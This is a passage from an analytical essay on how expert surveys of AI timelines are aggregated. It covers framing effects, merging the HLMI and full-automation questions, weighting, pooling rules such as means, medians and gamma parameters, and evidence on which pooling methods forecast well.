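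The midpoint of 17 and 34 is 25.5. The published figure is different because the analysts average the curves, not the dates. The form used earlier for Ana, Ben and Cleo, 1 − 2^(−t/m), shows roughly how this works. With medians of 17 and 34 years, the average reaches 50% when

½ (1 − 2^(−t/17)) + ½ (1 − 2^(−t/34)) = ½

If x is 2^(−t/34), then 2^(−t/17) is x², and the equation becomes x² + x = 1. So x is about 0.618, and t is 34 × log₂(1/0.618), or 23.6 years. At that point one group's curve is at 62% and the other's is at 38%. The real curves have different shapes, so the close match with 24 is partly luck.

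The gap between the dates from respondents given different framings is larger than the 13-year drop in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though ChatGPT launched between those surveys.

The drop doesn't seem to come from the merger, because each wave splits its respondents evenly between the framings. Even the later of the two 2023 group forecasts, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37. To test whether the drop was significant, Grace and colleagues used only answers from people asked for years. After excluding the most extreme answers, they found that the average answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years sooner than in 2022 (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4).

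The effect appears in the raw answers, before any curves are averaged. People asked for years gave medians of 5, 20 and 50, which imply chances of about 24%, 50% and 80% within 10, 20 and 40 years. People asked for those chances directly gave medians of only 10%, 30% and 50%. These are lower at all three points, so the people asked for chances aren't just less certain about the same date.

For some milestones, answers differ as much between the two framings as they do among people given the same framing. In Adamczewski's plot of the 2023 answers about automating the job of retail salesperson, about 85% of people asked for years gave 2043 or an earlier year for a 50% chance of automation. Among people asked for probabilities, the median chance by 2043 was only 50%.

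The gap was harder to measure in 2016, when the survey was smaller. Grace and colleagues ran a regression on each respondent's median year, controlling for region, seniority, citations and gender. They found that people asked for years expected HLMI about 29% sooner than people asked for probabilities, though given the standard error, the difference could be anywhere from 1% to 49%.

### Is one framing more accurate?

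Analysts combine the answers to the two HLMI framings even though they clearly differ. The 2016 team averaged them because it had no clear guidance on which framing is more accurate. Groups are usually combined for a different reason, which is that their answers are similar. For instance, half the respondents to the 2023 survey saw an extra example in a question about AI safety research, and Grace and colleagues combined the two halves after finding no significant difference between them.

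Averaging is sensible when we don't know which framing produces the better forecast. Suppose one framing gives 30% and the other 60% for the same year. If the event happens by then, the squared errors are 0.49 and 0.16, which average 0.325, while the merged forecast of 45% has a squared error of 0.3025. If the event doesn't happen, the figures are 0.225 and 0.2025. In both cases, the merged forecast does better than picking a framing at random would on average. It can still do worse than the better framing, so evidence about which framing is better would be useful.

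AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* calls the evidence for the effect modest. The same pattern appeared among AI experts and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, whom the team used while preparing the 2016 survey. AI Impacts doesn't know which framing is more reliable.

Some guidance was available before 2016, though. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) compared two ways of eliciting someone's beliefs about an uncertain quantity. One fixes a probability, shown on a wheel, and elicits the matching value. The other fixes values and elicits their probabilities, like ESPAI's fixed-years framing. The second method was slightly but consistently better on accuracy and other measures, and most participants preferred it.

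This would favour the later HLMI date, but probably not by much. Giving the fixed-years group 60% of the weight instead of 50% moves the example from 23.6 years to 25.4, and giving it 75% moves it to 28.3. The experiment also used a series of comparisons, whereas ESPAI's respondents type numbers into boxes. A method that works slightly better for quantities researchers can check may have no advantage for an event that could be decades away.

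The narrower tasks in the 2016 survey allow a more direct check, because some of the forecast dates have passed. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the median forecasts. A Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Making every forecast later by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26, and making them all sooner by the same factor worsened it to 0.29.

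Those shifts are about as large as the effect of undoing the merger for HLMI in 2023, since 34 is 1.4 times 24 and 24 is 1.4 times 17. The result therefore supports a date in the middle, but only weakly, because Levermore had just seven data points at the 50% mark and one at the 90% mark, and rounded probabilities down between the dates that respondents had given. The framing gap may also be smaller for short-term tasks than for HLMI. Scoring the two groups' task forecasts separately would be a better test.

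### Tasks and occupations

ESPAI's designers originally treated HLMI and FAOL as versions of one question. In the supplement to their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues list three framings for eliciting HLMI predictions: direct questions about HLMI, questions about the automation of all occupations, and questions about recent progress, from which analysts can extrapolate.

The answers about tasks and occupations are far apart and in the wrong order. FAOL is dated later than HLMI, although its definition is slightly less demanding because it requires only that "machines could be built" for each occupation.

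The gap between HLMI and FAOL appears whether people were asked for probabilities or for years. Among those asked for probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 15 times as high for HLMI as for FAOL. Among those asked for years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL.

One possible cause is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. If this were the whole explanation, FAOL respondents would be starting from the HLMI curve and lowering it to allow for a catastrophe that ends AI research for good. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, FAOL reaches 20% in 2051, when HLMI is slightly above 50%. By 2110, FAOL is at 50% and HLMI at 80%. The catastrophe would therefore have to remove about 60% of the chance of automation by 2051, but only about 37% by 2110. Yet if its timing is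 unrelated to the speed of AI progress, the share it removes can only grow, because later arrival dates leave more time for the catastrophe to come first. A temporary disruption could make the share shrink, but respondents would have to think a long interruption in the next few decades more likely than not.

The questions that came before FAOL are a more plausible cause. They asked about four jobs and then about one of the last occupations to be automated. Someone who has said that mathematicians will be automatable in 80 years can hardly answer 30 years for all occupations. The HLMI group wasn't asked to think of the hardest task. The occupations respondents named most often in 2023 were in the "Computer and Mathematical" category, followed by the sciences, so many may have been thinking of work like their own.

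AI Impacts attributed the difference to the earlier questions, writing in its account of the 2016 results that asking about specific jobs "massively changes HLMI forecasts". But the people who answered those questions also got a different final question, so the survey can't show that the earlier questions caused the difference.

Respondents already gave late dates when asked about the single job of AI researcher, before they reached that final question. In 2016, the pooled date for HLMI was 30 years away among people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates and 74 years away among those who had studied in North America. For automating the job of AI researcher, the dates were 109 and 124 years away. The other job questions may have contributed to this delay. Answers within the block weren't fully consistent either. The Asian group's date for automating all occupations was 104 years away,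 five years sooner than its date for AI researchers, although the samples were small.

An experiment with four groups could separate the explanations. Two groups would answer the job questions first and two wouldn't, and within each pair one group would get the HLMI definition and the other the FAOL definition. All four would get the same instruction about science continuing. If the job questions cause the gap, asking them first should make the HLMI dates late too.

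Respondents may also have read FAOL as a different event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes it as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". If people writing about the survey can read it that way, some respondents probably did too, especially since the median time spent on the whole form was about 16 minutes.

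### The case for one number

Adamczewski merges HLMI and FAOL, and is moderately confident that this is an improvement. Adamczewski argues that the definitions are close enough to count as two framings of one question. A further, practical argument is that readers will remember only one number, and if given two, they can choose whichever suits them. Adamczewski still wants the separate results to be available.

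Grace and colleagues keep the answers to the two questions separate. They say the gap may come from the framing, from respondents not seeing the events as so closely connected, or from the other differences between the questions.

Merging makes sense if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, because 2047 and 2116 can't then both be good estimates, and a date in between is a reasonable hedge. If respondents were thinking of two events, such as machines becoming capable of all work and machines actually doing it, both dates could be right, and a merged date of, say, 2070 would then be wrong for both.

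Adamczewski answers objections to merging by pointing out that ESPAI's 2047 date already combines answers from people asked for years with answers from people asked for probabilities, even though these also differ systematically. Anyone who refuses on principle to combine framings that give different answers should therefore reject the 2047 date as well.

This is a fair point about consistency, but the two mergers can reasonably be treated differently. The years and probabilities groups saw the same definition of HLMI and the same instruction about science, and their questions ask for points on the same curve. HLMI and FAOL differ in their definitions, instructions and preceding questions. The gap between them is also larger, with one wait nearly four times the other, compared with twice for the years and probabilities groups. The headline curves combine the years and probabilities framings,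 but supplementary figures in both 2016 and 2023 show them separately, contrary to Adamczewski's claim that the authors didn't do this.

The argument about readers picking one question is stronger, since researchers who cite the survey mostly choose HLMI. But merging the answers only moves the choice from the reader to the analyst, who has to decide how much weight to give each question.

### Choosing the weights

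Use the same simple curves as before, now with medians of 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. If HLMI has weight w, the merged curve reaches 50% when

w × 2^(−t/24) + (1 − w) × 2^(−t/93) = 0.5

| Weight on HLMI | Weight on FAOL | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 24 |
| 69% (by number of respondents) | 31% | 34 |
| 50% | 50% | 44 |
| 25% | 75% | 65 |
| 0% | 100% | 93 |

Weighting every respondent equally gives a merged date of 2057, with HLMI counting for more because 1,714 people answered about it and 774 answered about FAOL. Weighting the two questions equally gives 2067.

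The real curves are flatter than these past 50%, which would make the merged dates later. Drawing straight lines between the 20%, 50% and 80% points from Adamczewski's rerun gives about 2067 with weights by respondent and 2080 with equal weights. Those dates should be upper limits, because a curve that gradually flattens lies above the straight lines between its points and so reaches each probability sooner. The choice of weights moves the date by 10 to 12 years under either calculation.

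The weight given to each framing matters much less when analysts merge only the years and probabilities framings, because those two groups are almost the same size. Weighting them by their actual sizes, 875 and 837, instead of equally changes the earlier result from 23.6 years to 23.4.

There is little reason to weight HLMI and FAOL by number of respondents. More people answered about HLMI because the surveyors assigned more people to that question, which is no evidence about which wording produces better forecasts. The split also changes over time. In 2016, there were 259 responses for HLMI and 97 for FAOL, so FAOL would have had 27% of the weight instead of 31%. Applying the 2016 split to the same two simple curves gives 32 years instead of 34, even though the forecasts are unchanged.

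Adamczewski gives the questions equal weight by resampling the FAOL answers, drawing from them repeatedly until there are as many as for HLMI. Each FAOL respondent then counts about 2.2 times on average. The extra copies contain no new information, so any calculation of statistical error still has to use 774 as the number of FAOL respondents.

Giving each FAOL curve 2.2 times the weight of each HLMI curve would produce the same result on average, without the small random element in resampling. If all 1,714 FAOL answers are random draws, chance will typically move the merged mean for any given year by up to about half a percentage point, enough to move the date by about a year.

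Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the result depends on which questions the analyst includes. A third framing from the designers of the 2016 survey, extrapolation from recent progress, gave a median projection of 19 years in 2023. It concerns human-level performance in each respondent's own area of AI, and Grace and colleagues warn that it is unclear what share of areas would have to reach that level before AI matched humans at everything. If an analyst still included it as a third curve with a median of 19 years and equal weight, the merged date in the simple example would move from 44 years away to 32.

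### Pooling people or pooling groups

When an analyst averages probabilities, averaging everyone at once gives the same curve as averaging each group first and then combining the two results, provided the weights are the same. Averaging the groups' dates gives a different result. The midpoint of 24 and 93 years is 58.5 years, while the merged curve with equal weights reaches 50% at 44 years.

Averaging the medians of two groups can give a different result from taking the median of everyone together, even when the groups are the same size. Suppose three people give HLMI a chance of 55%, 60% and 90% by some year, and three others give FAOL 0%, 2% and 50%. The group medians are 60% and 2%, which average 31%. The median of all six answers is 52.5%, halfway between 50% and 55%. With means instead of medians, both methods give about 43%.

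As with the camps that expected 2040 and 2080, a small change in group sizes can make the merged median jump if the two groups' answers don't overlap. Suppose 100 people give HLMI a probability between 60% and 90%, and another 100 give FAOL between 0% and 30%. The merged median is 45%, halfway between the highest FAOL answer and the lowest HLMI answer, so it depends entirely on the least typical person in each group. With 101 people in the HLMI group and 99 in the FAOL group, the median becomes the lowest HLMI answer, 60%. With the numbers reversed, it becomes the highest FAOL answer, 30%. Equal weighting seems the fairest choice, but it puts the median in the gap between the groups.

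Weighting by respondent would avoid the gap but nearly remove FAOL from the result. If every FAOL answer were below every HLMI answer, the median across the 1,714 HLMI and 774 FAOL respondents would be the 27th percentile of the HLMI group. Respondents could then change their FAOL forecasts from 20% to 1% without affecting the median.

The real answers overlap enough to prevent the worst of this. Both questions asked some people for the chance within 20 years, so the replies can be compared without fitted curves. The 85th percentile for FAOL was 30%, the same as the median for HLMI. Straight lines between the published percentiles give rough merged medians:

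| Chance within 20 years | Equal weights | Weights by respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all answers | 23.5% | 27.7% |
| Median of all answers | about 17% | about 22% |
| Average of the two group medians | 16% | 21% |

At this date, the order of operations changes the median by only about one percentage point, the weights change it by about five, and the choice between mean and median changes the result by about six. The order could matter more for later years, when FAOL opinion splits into one cluster near zero and another near one. Adamczewski's merged curve, which uses equal weights and a median, reaches 50% in 2073, close to that split.

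The merged figures also combine disagreement among experts with the effect of question framing. Because the surveyors assigned questions at random, the HLMI and FAOL groups should hold much the same views on average, so the gap between their answers comes mostly from the framing. Adamczewski acknowledges that purists might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable", but considers merging necessary to get a useful result.

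A survey can avoid both mergers by asking everyone one question in one way. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for AGI in LEAP's eighth wave, with a definition that refers to both occupations and tasks. LEAP's conditional median of 2050 therefore doesn't depend on how different wordings are weighted. But with only one wording, we can't tell how the answers would have differed if the question had mentioned only tasks, or had come after a list of jobs. AI Impacts found in earlier waves that wording affects the answers, so it keeps asking its questions in several ways.

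## How far the date moves when the same data are reanalysed

The 2023 ESPAI survey has yielded two sets of published dates. Grace and colleagues gave 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Adamczewski then reran their method on the same answers and built a new curve that merges the two questions and reaches 50% in 2073. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommended the new analysis as an improvement, but the journal version of the original paper, published in October 2025, keeps the old method and dates.

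Adamczewski gives three dates for each curve:

| Curve | Pooling rule | Individual curves | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | Mean of probabilities | Gamma | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | Mean of probabilities | Gamma | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged | Median curve | Exact fit | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% date is 26 years later in the last row than in the first. The two rows differ in the questions they cover, the pooling rule and the family of individual curves, and any of the three could explain the gap.

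The merged curve is also the narrowest, which is odd because it combines two groups with such different answers. It rises from 20% to 80% in 55 years, compared with 79 years for the HLMI curve and 792 for the FAOL curve.

### Taking the changes one at a time

The family of curves is the easiest to rule out, since Adamczewski found that it hardly affects the pooled result.

The best evidence on the 50% date is in a footnote, where Adamczewski reports that separate HLMI and FAOL curves drawn with the new settings (medians and exact-fit curves) have median years "very similar" to the original ones. HLMI therefore stays near 2047 even when the pooling rule and the curve family both change, which leaves merging HLMI and FAOL as the explanation for the move to 2073. "Very similar" may still allow for a difference of a few years. Within each framing, the median reply for a 50% chance of HLMI was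 three to six years later than the date from averaged curves.

The 80% date, by contrast, must have moved because Adamczewski used the median instead of the mean. An average of two curves always lies between them, so merging the questions but keeping the mean would have put the 80% date between 2110 and 2843. The actual date, 2103, is earlier than either.

The missing step, a merged curve that still uses means, can be estimated from published dates. In 2037, the FAOL curve is at 10% and a straight line between the known points puts HLMI at about 31%, so their average passes 20% around then. The range for 50% comes from the earlier equal-weight calculations. If both curves keep flattening after they pass 50%, their average can't reach 80% before about 2140.

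| Step | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI by the original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Merge with FAOL at equal weight, keeping means (estimated) | about 2037 | about 2067 to 2080 | 2140 or later |
| Switch to medians and exact-fit curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

On these figures, the merger accounts for nearly all of the change at 50% but only about a third of the change at 20%. At 80%, merging delays the date by decades, and using the median then moves it earlier by even more. Adamczewski rates the median's numerical impact as "high", which is right for the 20% and 80% dates but not for the headline 50% date.

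An analyst could replace the middle row's estimates with exact dates by changing one setting at a time in tadamcz's public code.

### Why the mean and the median part company

Adamczewski plotted mean and median curves for HLMI, FAOL and the four jobs in the survey. In all six plots, the median curve starts below the mean, crosses it, and finishes above. It therefore reaches low probabilities later and high probabilities sooner, which makes the forecast look more certain.

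The pattern follows from how opinion is spread at different dates. These are the raw answers from people asked for the probability of FAOL:

| Years ahead | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 6.0% |
| 20 | 0% | 2% | 30% | 12.3% |
| 50 | 0% | 10% | 60% | 24.7% |

Most respondents give answers near the lowest possible value, and the minority who answer far higher raise the mean but not the median. Even for forecasts 50 years ahead, the mean is more than twice the median.

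The skew reverses for years by which most respondents think the event will probably have happened. FAOL is too distant for the raw answers to show this, but the answers about retail sales do, because respondents expect machines to take over that job much sooner. For 2033, those answers have a tail of high probabilities. For 2073, the median is 90% and more than a quarter of respondents said 100%, so the tail consists of low probabilities, which pull the mean down.

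The merged HLMI and FAOL curve has the same two skews. In 2048 its median is 20% and the middle half of respondents range from 1% to 60%, so the upper quartile is about twice as far from the median as the lower one. By 2103 the median is 80% and the middle half range from 25% to 100%, so the lower quartile is now farther from the median.

Somewhere between these dates the high and low answers balance, and the mean equals the median. Because probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%, this tends to happen when the mean and median are near 50%. The choice between them can therefore change the 20% and 80% dates a lot but the 50% date very little. This is not guaranteed, because a group's answers can also be lopsided around 50%.

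### Two camps on full automation

The histograms that Adamczewski drew from the individual FAOL curves show the same cycle in a more extreme form. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents give very low probabilities and a few give high ones. By 2080 and 2100, respondents are split between the two clusters near 0% and 100%. By 2200 the median is above the mean, and for 2500 most respondents are nearly certain, but a sizeable minority keeps the mean far below the median. The HLMI forecasts are skewed in the same two ways, but less strongly.

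A division like this makes the 50% date depend little on the pooling rule. Suppose that, for some year, a share s of respondents are practically certain that FAOL will have arrived and the rest are practically certain that it won't. The mean of their probabilities is s. The median is near 0% until s passes one half and near 100% afterwards, so the mean and the median cross 50% at about the same time.

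The geometric mean of odds needs clipping here. With limits of 10% and 90%, everyone in the late camp has odds of 1 to 9 and everyone in the early camp has odds of 9 to 1, so the pooled odds are

O = 9^s × (1/9)^(1−s) = 9^(2s−1)

With limits of 1% and 99%, the 9 becomes 99. Converted to probabilities, the results are:

| Share nearly certain it will have arrived | Mean of probabilities | Odds clipped at 10% and 90% | Odds clipped at 1% and 99% | Median |
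|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 15% | 2% | near 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 29% | 14% | near 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 71% | 86% | near 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 85% | 98% | near 100% |

All the rules reach 50% when the camps are equal in size. Before and after that, they can differ greatly.

The middle columns also help explain why odds clipped at about 1:10 roughly match the mean in Adamczewski's plots. Limits of 10% and 90% keep the result within about five points of the mean throughout, while limits of 1% and 99% move it towards the median. Allowing more extreme odds therefore makes the curve steeper, but has little effect on the 50% date when the group is divided.

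The clusters may partly reflect the analysis as well as differences of opinion. Half the respondents gave no probability for any year after 2073, so their probabilities for 2080 and 2100 are extrapolated from fitted curves. The two question framings also produce different dates, which widens the spread. But some of the division is real, because it also appears among respondents who were asked for years. At least 15% of them put the 90% year for FAOL within 35 years, and at least 15% put even the 10% year a century or more away. The first group's probability for 2100 must therefore be at least 90%, and the second group's at most 10%.

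### Six years of unexplained difference

Adamczewski's rerun of the original method matches the published date for HLMI, but gives 2110 for FAOL instead of the published 2116. The reanalysis reports both FAOL dates without explaining the difference.

Small differences in the code or data cleaning are the most likely cause. For the original analysis, the analysts had to run notebook cells by hand in an undocumented order, and Adamczewski replaced the notebooks with entirely new code. Such differences have changed dates from this survey series before. In their January 2024 preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues moved the 2022 survey's HLMI date from 2059 to 2060 and attributed the change to small code changes and better data cleaning. The 2016 survey's FAOL date also changed, from 2138 (122 years away) in the first paper to 2136 in the 2025 journal article.

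A very small change in the curve could move the FAOL date by six years. The curve rises by about 0.5 percentage points a year between 20% and 50%, but by only about 0.04 points a year between 50% and 80%. Its slope around 2110 should be between these two rates, so a six-year shift corresponds to a change of between 0.25 and 3 points. Two of the 774 respondents could produce a 0.25-point change by moving from one cluster to the other. The same change would move the HLMI date by about six months at most, which rounding could easily hide.

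The first fitted curves to check are those for people who answered 0% for all three years, because these curves can depend on where the optimiser starts. The answers are public, so someone with both sets of fitted curves could compare them person by person to see whether this explains the difference. Until then, 2116 shouldn't be treated as precise to the year.

### The 2016 and 2019 answers

Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers because they wanted to compare them with their own survey. They therefore applied their own rule, the median of gamma parameters, to the older data. Their supplementary tables give these dates for HLMI, alongside the ones that Grace and colleagues first published:

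| Answers and pooling rule | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, mean of probabilities (as first published) | 2025 | not given | 2061 | not given | not given |
| 2016, median of gamma parameters | 2032 | 2039 | 2058 | 2086 | 2106 |
| 2019, median of gamma parameters | 2034 | 2041 | 2060 | 2088 | 2107 |

The middle of the curve again hardly moves. For the 2016 answers, the new rule makes the 50% date three years earlier and the 10% date seven years later, so the interval between them shrinks from 36 years to 26.

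For the 2019 answers, Zhang and colleagues got a 50% date of about 2060 whether they used this rule, the mean of probabilities or LOESS. Their main curve, which uses this rule, is the steepest of the three, reaching 10% in 2034 and 90% in 2107. The other two should reach 10% earlier and 90% later, but the supplement tabulates only the main curve. This rule always produces a single gamma distribution, and the main curve's dates fit one with a shape of about 2.4 and a scale of about 19.5 years.

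Mixing the methods would distort a comparison between the surveys. With the same rule for both, the 50% date moved two years later between 2016 and 2019, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Comparing 2060 from the 2019 survey with the 2061 published for the 2016 survey would instead suggest that researchers had become slightly more optimistic. The distortion is larger for the 10% date, which moved by two years under the same rule but would appear to move nine years later if 2034 were compared with the published 2025.

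For at least one of the narrower tasks, the pooling rule does seem to have moved the 50% date. In 2016, 37 people forecast when AI would outperform professional game testers on all Atari games. Eighteen gave years, with a median of 10 years for a 50% chance. The other 19 gave probabilities, with a median of 50% and a mean of 49% for 10 years ahead. Both groups' answers therefore imply a 50% date of about 2026, but the date calculated from the median gamma parameters is late 2033.

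Half of the people who gave years put the probability at 90% or more by late 2033, and an average of everyone's probabilities would be above 50% by then. The rule probably gives a later date because it combines the shape of one person's forecast with the scale of another's, which caused the same kind of delay for the five invented respondents earlier.

The delay also exaggerates how much opinion changed. Under the same rule, the date for the Atari task from the 2019 survey is 2024, so the forecast appears to have moved nearly ten years earlier. The median raw answer from people asked to answer in years went from 10 years after the 2016 survey to 4 years after the 2019 one, or from about 2026 to about 2023.

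### What each choice moves

In the table below, "about" marks dates estimated from published figures, and "close to" marks cases where the analysts reported little change without giving a date.

| Choice | Answers | 50% date before | 50% date after | Part of the curve that moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-fit curves instead of gamma | HLMI, 2023 | 2047 | close to 2047 | Very little anywhere |
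| New code for the same method | FAOL, 2023 | 2116 | 2110 | The flat stretch around 50% |
| Median instead of mean | HLMI, 2023 | 2047 | close to 2047 | 20% date later, 80% date earlier |
| Median instead of mean | FAOL, 2023 | 2116 | close to 2116 | The same, but more strongly |
| Odds clipped at about 1:10 instead of mean | HLMI, 2023 | 2047 | close to 2047 | Little |
| Merging with FAOL at equal weight, using medians | HLMI, 2023 | close to 2047 | 2073 | The middle most clearly |
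| One framing instead of both | HLMI, 2023 | 2047 | 2040 or 2057 | The whole curve |
| FAOL instead of HLMI | 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | The whole curve, above all the late part |
| Median of gamma parameters instead of mean | HLMI, 2016 | 2061 | 2058 | 10% date seven years later |
| Median of gamma parameters instead of mean | HLMI, 2019 | close to 2060 | 2060 | Both ends, giving a steeper curve |
| LOESS instead of median of gamma parameters | HLMI, 2019 | 2060 | close to 2060 | Both ends, giving a flatter curve |
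| Median of gamma parameters instead of raw medians | Atari games, 2016 | about 2026 | late 2033 | The middle |

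## Which pooling rules have forecast well

Reanalysing a survey shows how far each pooling rule moves the date, but not which date is closest to the truth. To judge accuracy, analysts need forecasts of events whose outcomes are now known, and a way to score those forecasts.

### Calibration, sharpness and scores

Suppose it rains on 50 days out of 100, and three forecasters each give a chance of rain every morning. The first always says 50%. The second says 80% on 50 of the days, 40 of which are wet, and 20% on the other 50, 10 of which are wet. The third says 100% whenever the second says 80%, and 0% whenever the second says 20%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.20.

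A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days when they say 80%, and the same holds for every other probability they give. The first two forecasters are calibrated and the third is overconfident. Sharpness is how close the forecasts are to 0% or 100%, regardless of the outcome, and the third forecaster is the sharpest. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, describe the general goal as maximising sharpness while staying calibrated, which here favours the second forecaster.

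The Brier score favours the second forecaster too, because it is a proper scoring rule, which means people get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 80% expects a score of 0.16 from saying so and a worse 0.20 from saying 100%.

Calibration works slightly differently for a forecast of a date. The test uses the height of each forecast curve in the year its event happened. Over many events, these heights should spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If too many are near 0% or 100%, the curves are too narrow, and if they bunch around 50%, the curves are too wide.

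### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious

Gneiting and Ranjan prove that averaging the probabilities of calibrated people gives an underconfident pool, unless those people always agree. Suppose two people each see a different clue. The clues are independent and equally likely to be good or bad. The event happens 90% of the time when both clues are good, 50% when they conflict and 10% when both are bad. A person who sees a good clue should say 70%, the average of 90% and 50%, and a person who sees a bad clue should say 30%. Both people are then calibrated. When both say 70%, their average is 70%, but the event happens 90% of the time.

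The median and the geometric mean of odds also give 70% here, so only extremizing would help. The average is still better than either person alone, with a Brier score of 0.19 against 0.21. Someone who saw both clues would score 0.17.

Now suppose both people are overconfident and say 90% after a good clue and 10% after a bad one. Each scores 0.25, no better than someone who always says 50%. But their average is 90% when both clues are good, 50% when they conflict and 10% when both are bad, which is exactly right. According to Gneiting and Ranjan, this helps explain why plain averaging has worked well in practice, where individual forecasts are often too narrow.

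The proof for whole curves is short. Let Z be the height of a person's curve at the outcome. For a calibrated person, Z spreads evenly between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. The height of the averaged curve is the average of everyone's Z. For two calibrated people whose heights have correlation ρ, its variance is

var(Z̄) = (1/12) × (1 + ρ) / 2

which is below 1/12 unless ρ is 1. The outcomes therefore bunch towards the middle of the pooled curve, so the curve is too wide.

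Weather forecasters have corrected for this by shrinking each curve around its own median before averaging. In one application that Gneiting and Ranjan cite, the estimated shrinkage factors ranged from 0.65 to 1.03. Choosing the factor requires a record of past forecasts and outcomes.

Whether a survey's average is too wide therefore depends on how overconfident the respondents are. Han and Budescu (2019), in *A universal method for evaluating the quality of aggregators*, review experiments in which people were mostly overconfident, though the degree varied with the question. When accounting students forecast the prices of 40 stocks, their 50% ranges were too wide, their 70% ranges were about right and their 90% ranges were too narrow. Answers to ESPAI's 10% and 90% questions together give an 80% range. The stock result suggests that the same person can be underconfident in the middle of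 a forecast and overconfident in its tails, although forecasts of stock prices a few months ahead are a poor guide to forecasts of AI decades ahead.

### Economists' forecasts and expert panels

Two of the main comparisons of averaging probabilities with averaging quantiles reach opposite conclusions. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, by Lichtendahl and colleagues, compared the two methods using forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters. Averaging quantiles did better, both when the average of probabilities was underconfident and when it was overconfident.

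Cooke used 49 studies in which panels of experts gave quantiles for uncertain quantities. For each study, a statistical test compared how often the true values fell between the pooled quantiles with how often they should have. The table shows in how many of the 49 studies the test rejected the hypothesis that the pooled forecast was accurate:

| Pooling rule | Rejected at the 5% level | Rejected at the 0.1% level |
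|---|---|---|
| Quantile averaging | 28 | 15 |
| Mean of probabilities, equal weights | 2 | 1 |
| Mean of probabilities, weights based on performance | 3 | 1 |

Even if every pooled forecast were perfectly calibrated, chance alone would produce two or three rejections at the 5% level. The equal-weight average, which is ESPAI's rule, therefore did about as well as it could on this test. But the test measures only calibration, so the forecaster who said 50% every day would pass it too. Cooke found that quantile averages were the most informative of the three, meaning the sharpest, so their 28 rejections came from that sharpness.

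A simple model can explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a large crowd forecasts some quantity, and all the errors follow normal distributions. Each person's central estimate differs from the crowd's by a personal error with a standard deviation of 3. The crowd's central estimate misses the outcome by an error with a standard deviation of 4, which everyone shares. Personal errors cancel in a large crowd but the shared error doesn't, so the ideal pooled curve has a standard deviation of 4. This is what the rules produce:

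| Standard deviation of each person's own forecast | Mean of probabilities | Quantile averaging or median curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (calibrated) | 5.8 | 5 |
| 4 (somewhat overconfident) | 5 | 4 |
| 2.6 (very overconfident) | 4 | 2.6 |

A calibrated person has to allow for both errors, which takes a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²), or 5. Averaging probabilities then widens the forecast further by adding the disagreement between people. Quantile averaging ignores that disagreement, so its spread is exactly right if people have forgotten to allow only for their personal errors, but far too narrow if they have also badly underestimated the error they share.

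The top row also fits the result in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, where Hora and colleagues showed that the median curve is better calibrated than the mean of probabilities when the experts are independent and well calibrated. That result is limited evidence about overconfident experts, and the median curve is the worse of the two in the bottom row.

The economists in Lichtendahl's data forecast familiar quantities from much the same published statistics, so many of their differences may be small personal errors. Cooke's panels covered various fields, and their members may have been more overconfident. That would put the economists in the upper rows of the table and the panels near the bottom. But the model can't explain why quantile averaging also did better when the average of probabilities was already too narrow, since quantile averaging gives an even narrower forecast.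 Lichtendahl and colleagues suggest that the shape of the quantile average can make up for this.

Results from other fields are mixed. Of the studies that Taylor and Meng review, two on next-day electricity prices favour averaging probabilities, a third favours averaging quantiles, and one on wave heights finds little difference between the two. Their own test, on forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in the United States, supports their compromise of averaging along a sloping line. They treat the choice as an empirical question for each application.

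The choice of accuracy measure may also matter. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) applies five measures to 6,864 expert estimates from 49 panel studies and finds that the measures behave differently. The choice of measure probably doesn't explain a gap as large as Cooke's 28 rejections to 2, but it might explain smaller gaps between rules.

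### Tests on forecasts of dates

Growth rates and wave heights are amounts, whereas timelines surveys ask when something will happen. Zhang's team cited research on timing questions when they switched from the mean of probabilities to the median of gamma parameters. That research included Tidwell's 2017 dissertation, *Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief*.

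The dissertation supports the switch to median parameters less than one might expect. The method that performed best across a variety of measures was a mixture of the forecasters' distributions, fitted with a Bayesian model. A mixture combines people's probabilities, so it is closer to ESPAI's rule than to a single gamma curve with median parameters. The median of parameters could still have beaten the plain average, but the dissertation mainly recommends a different method.

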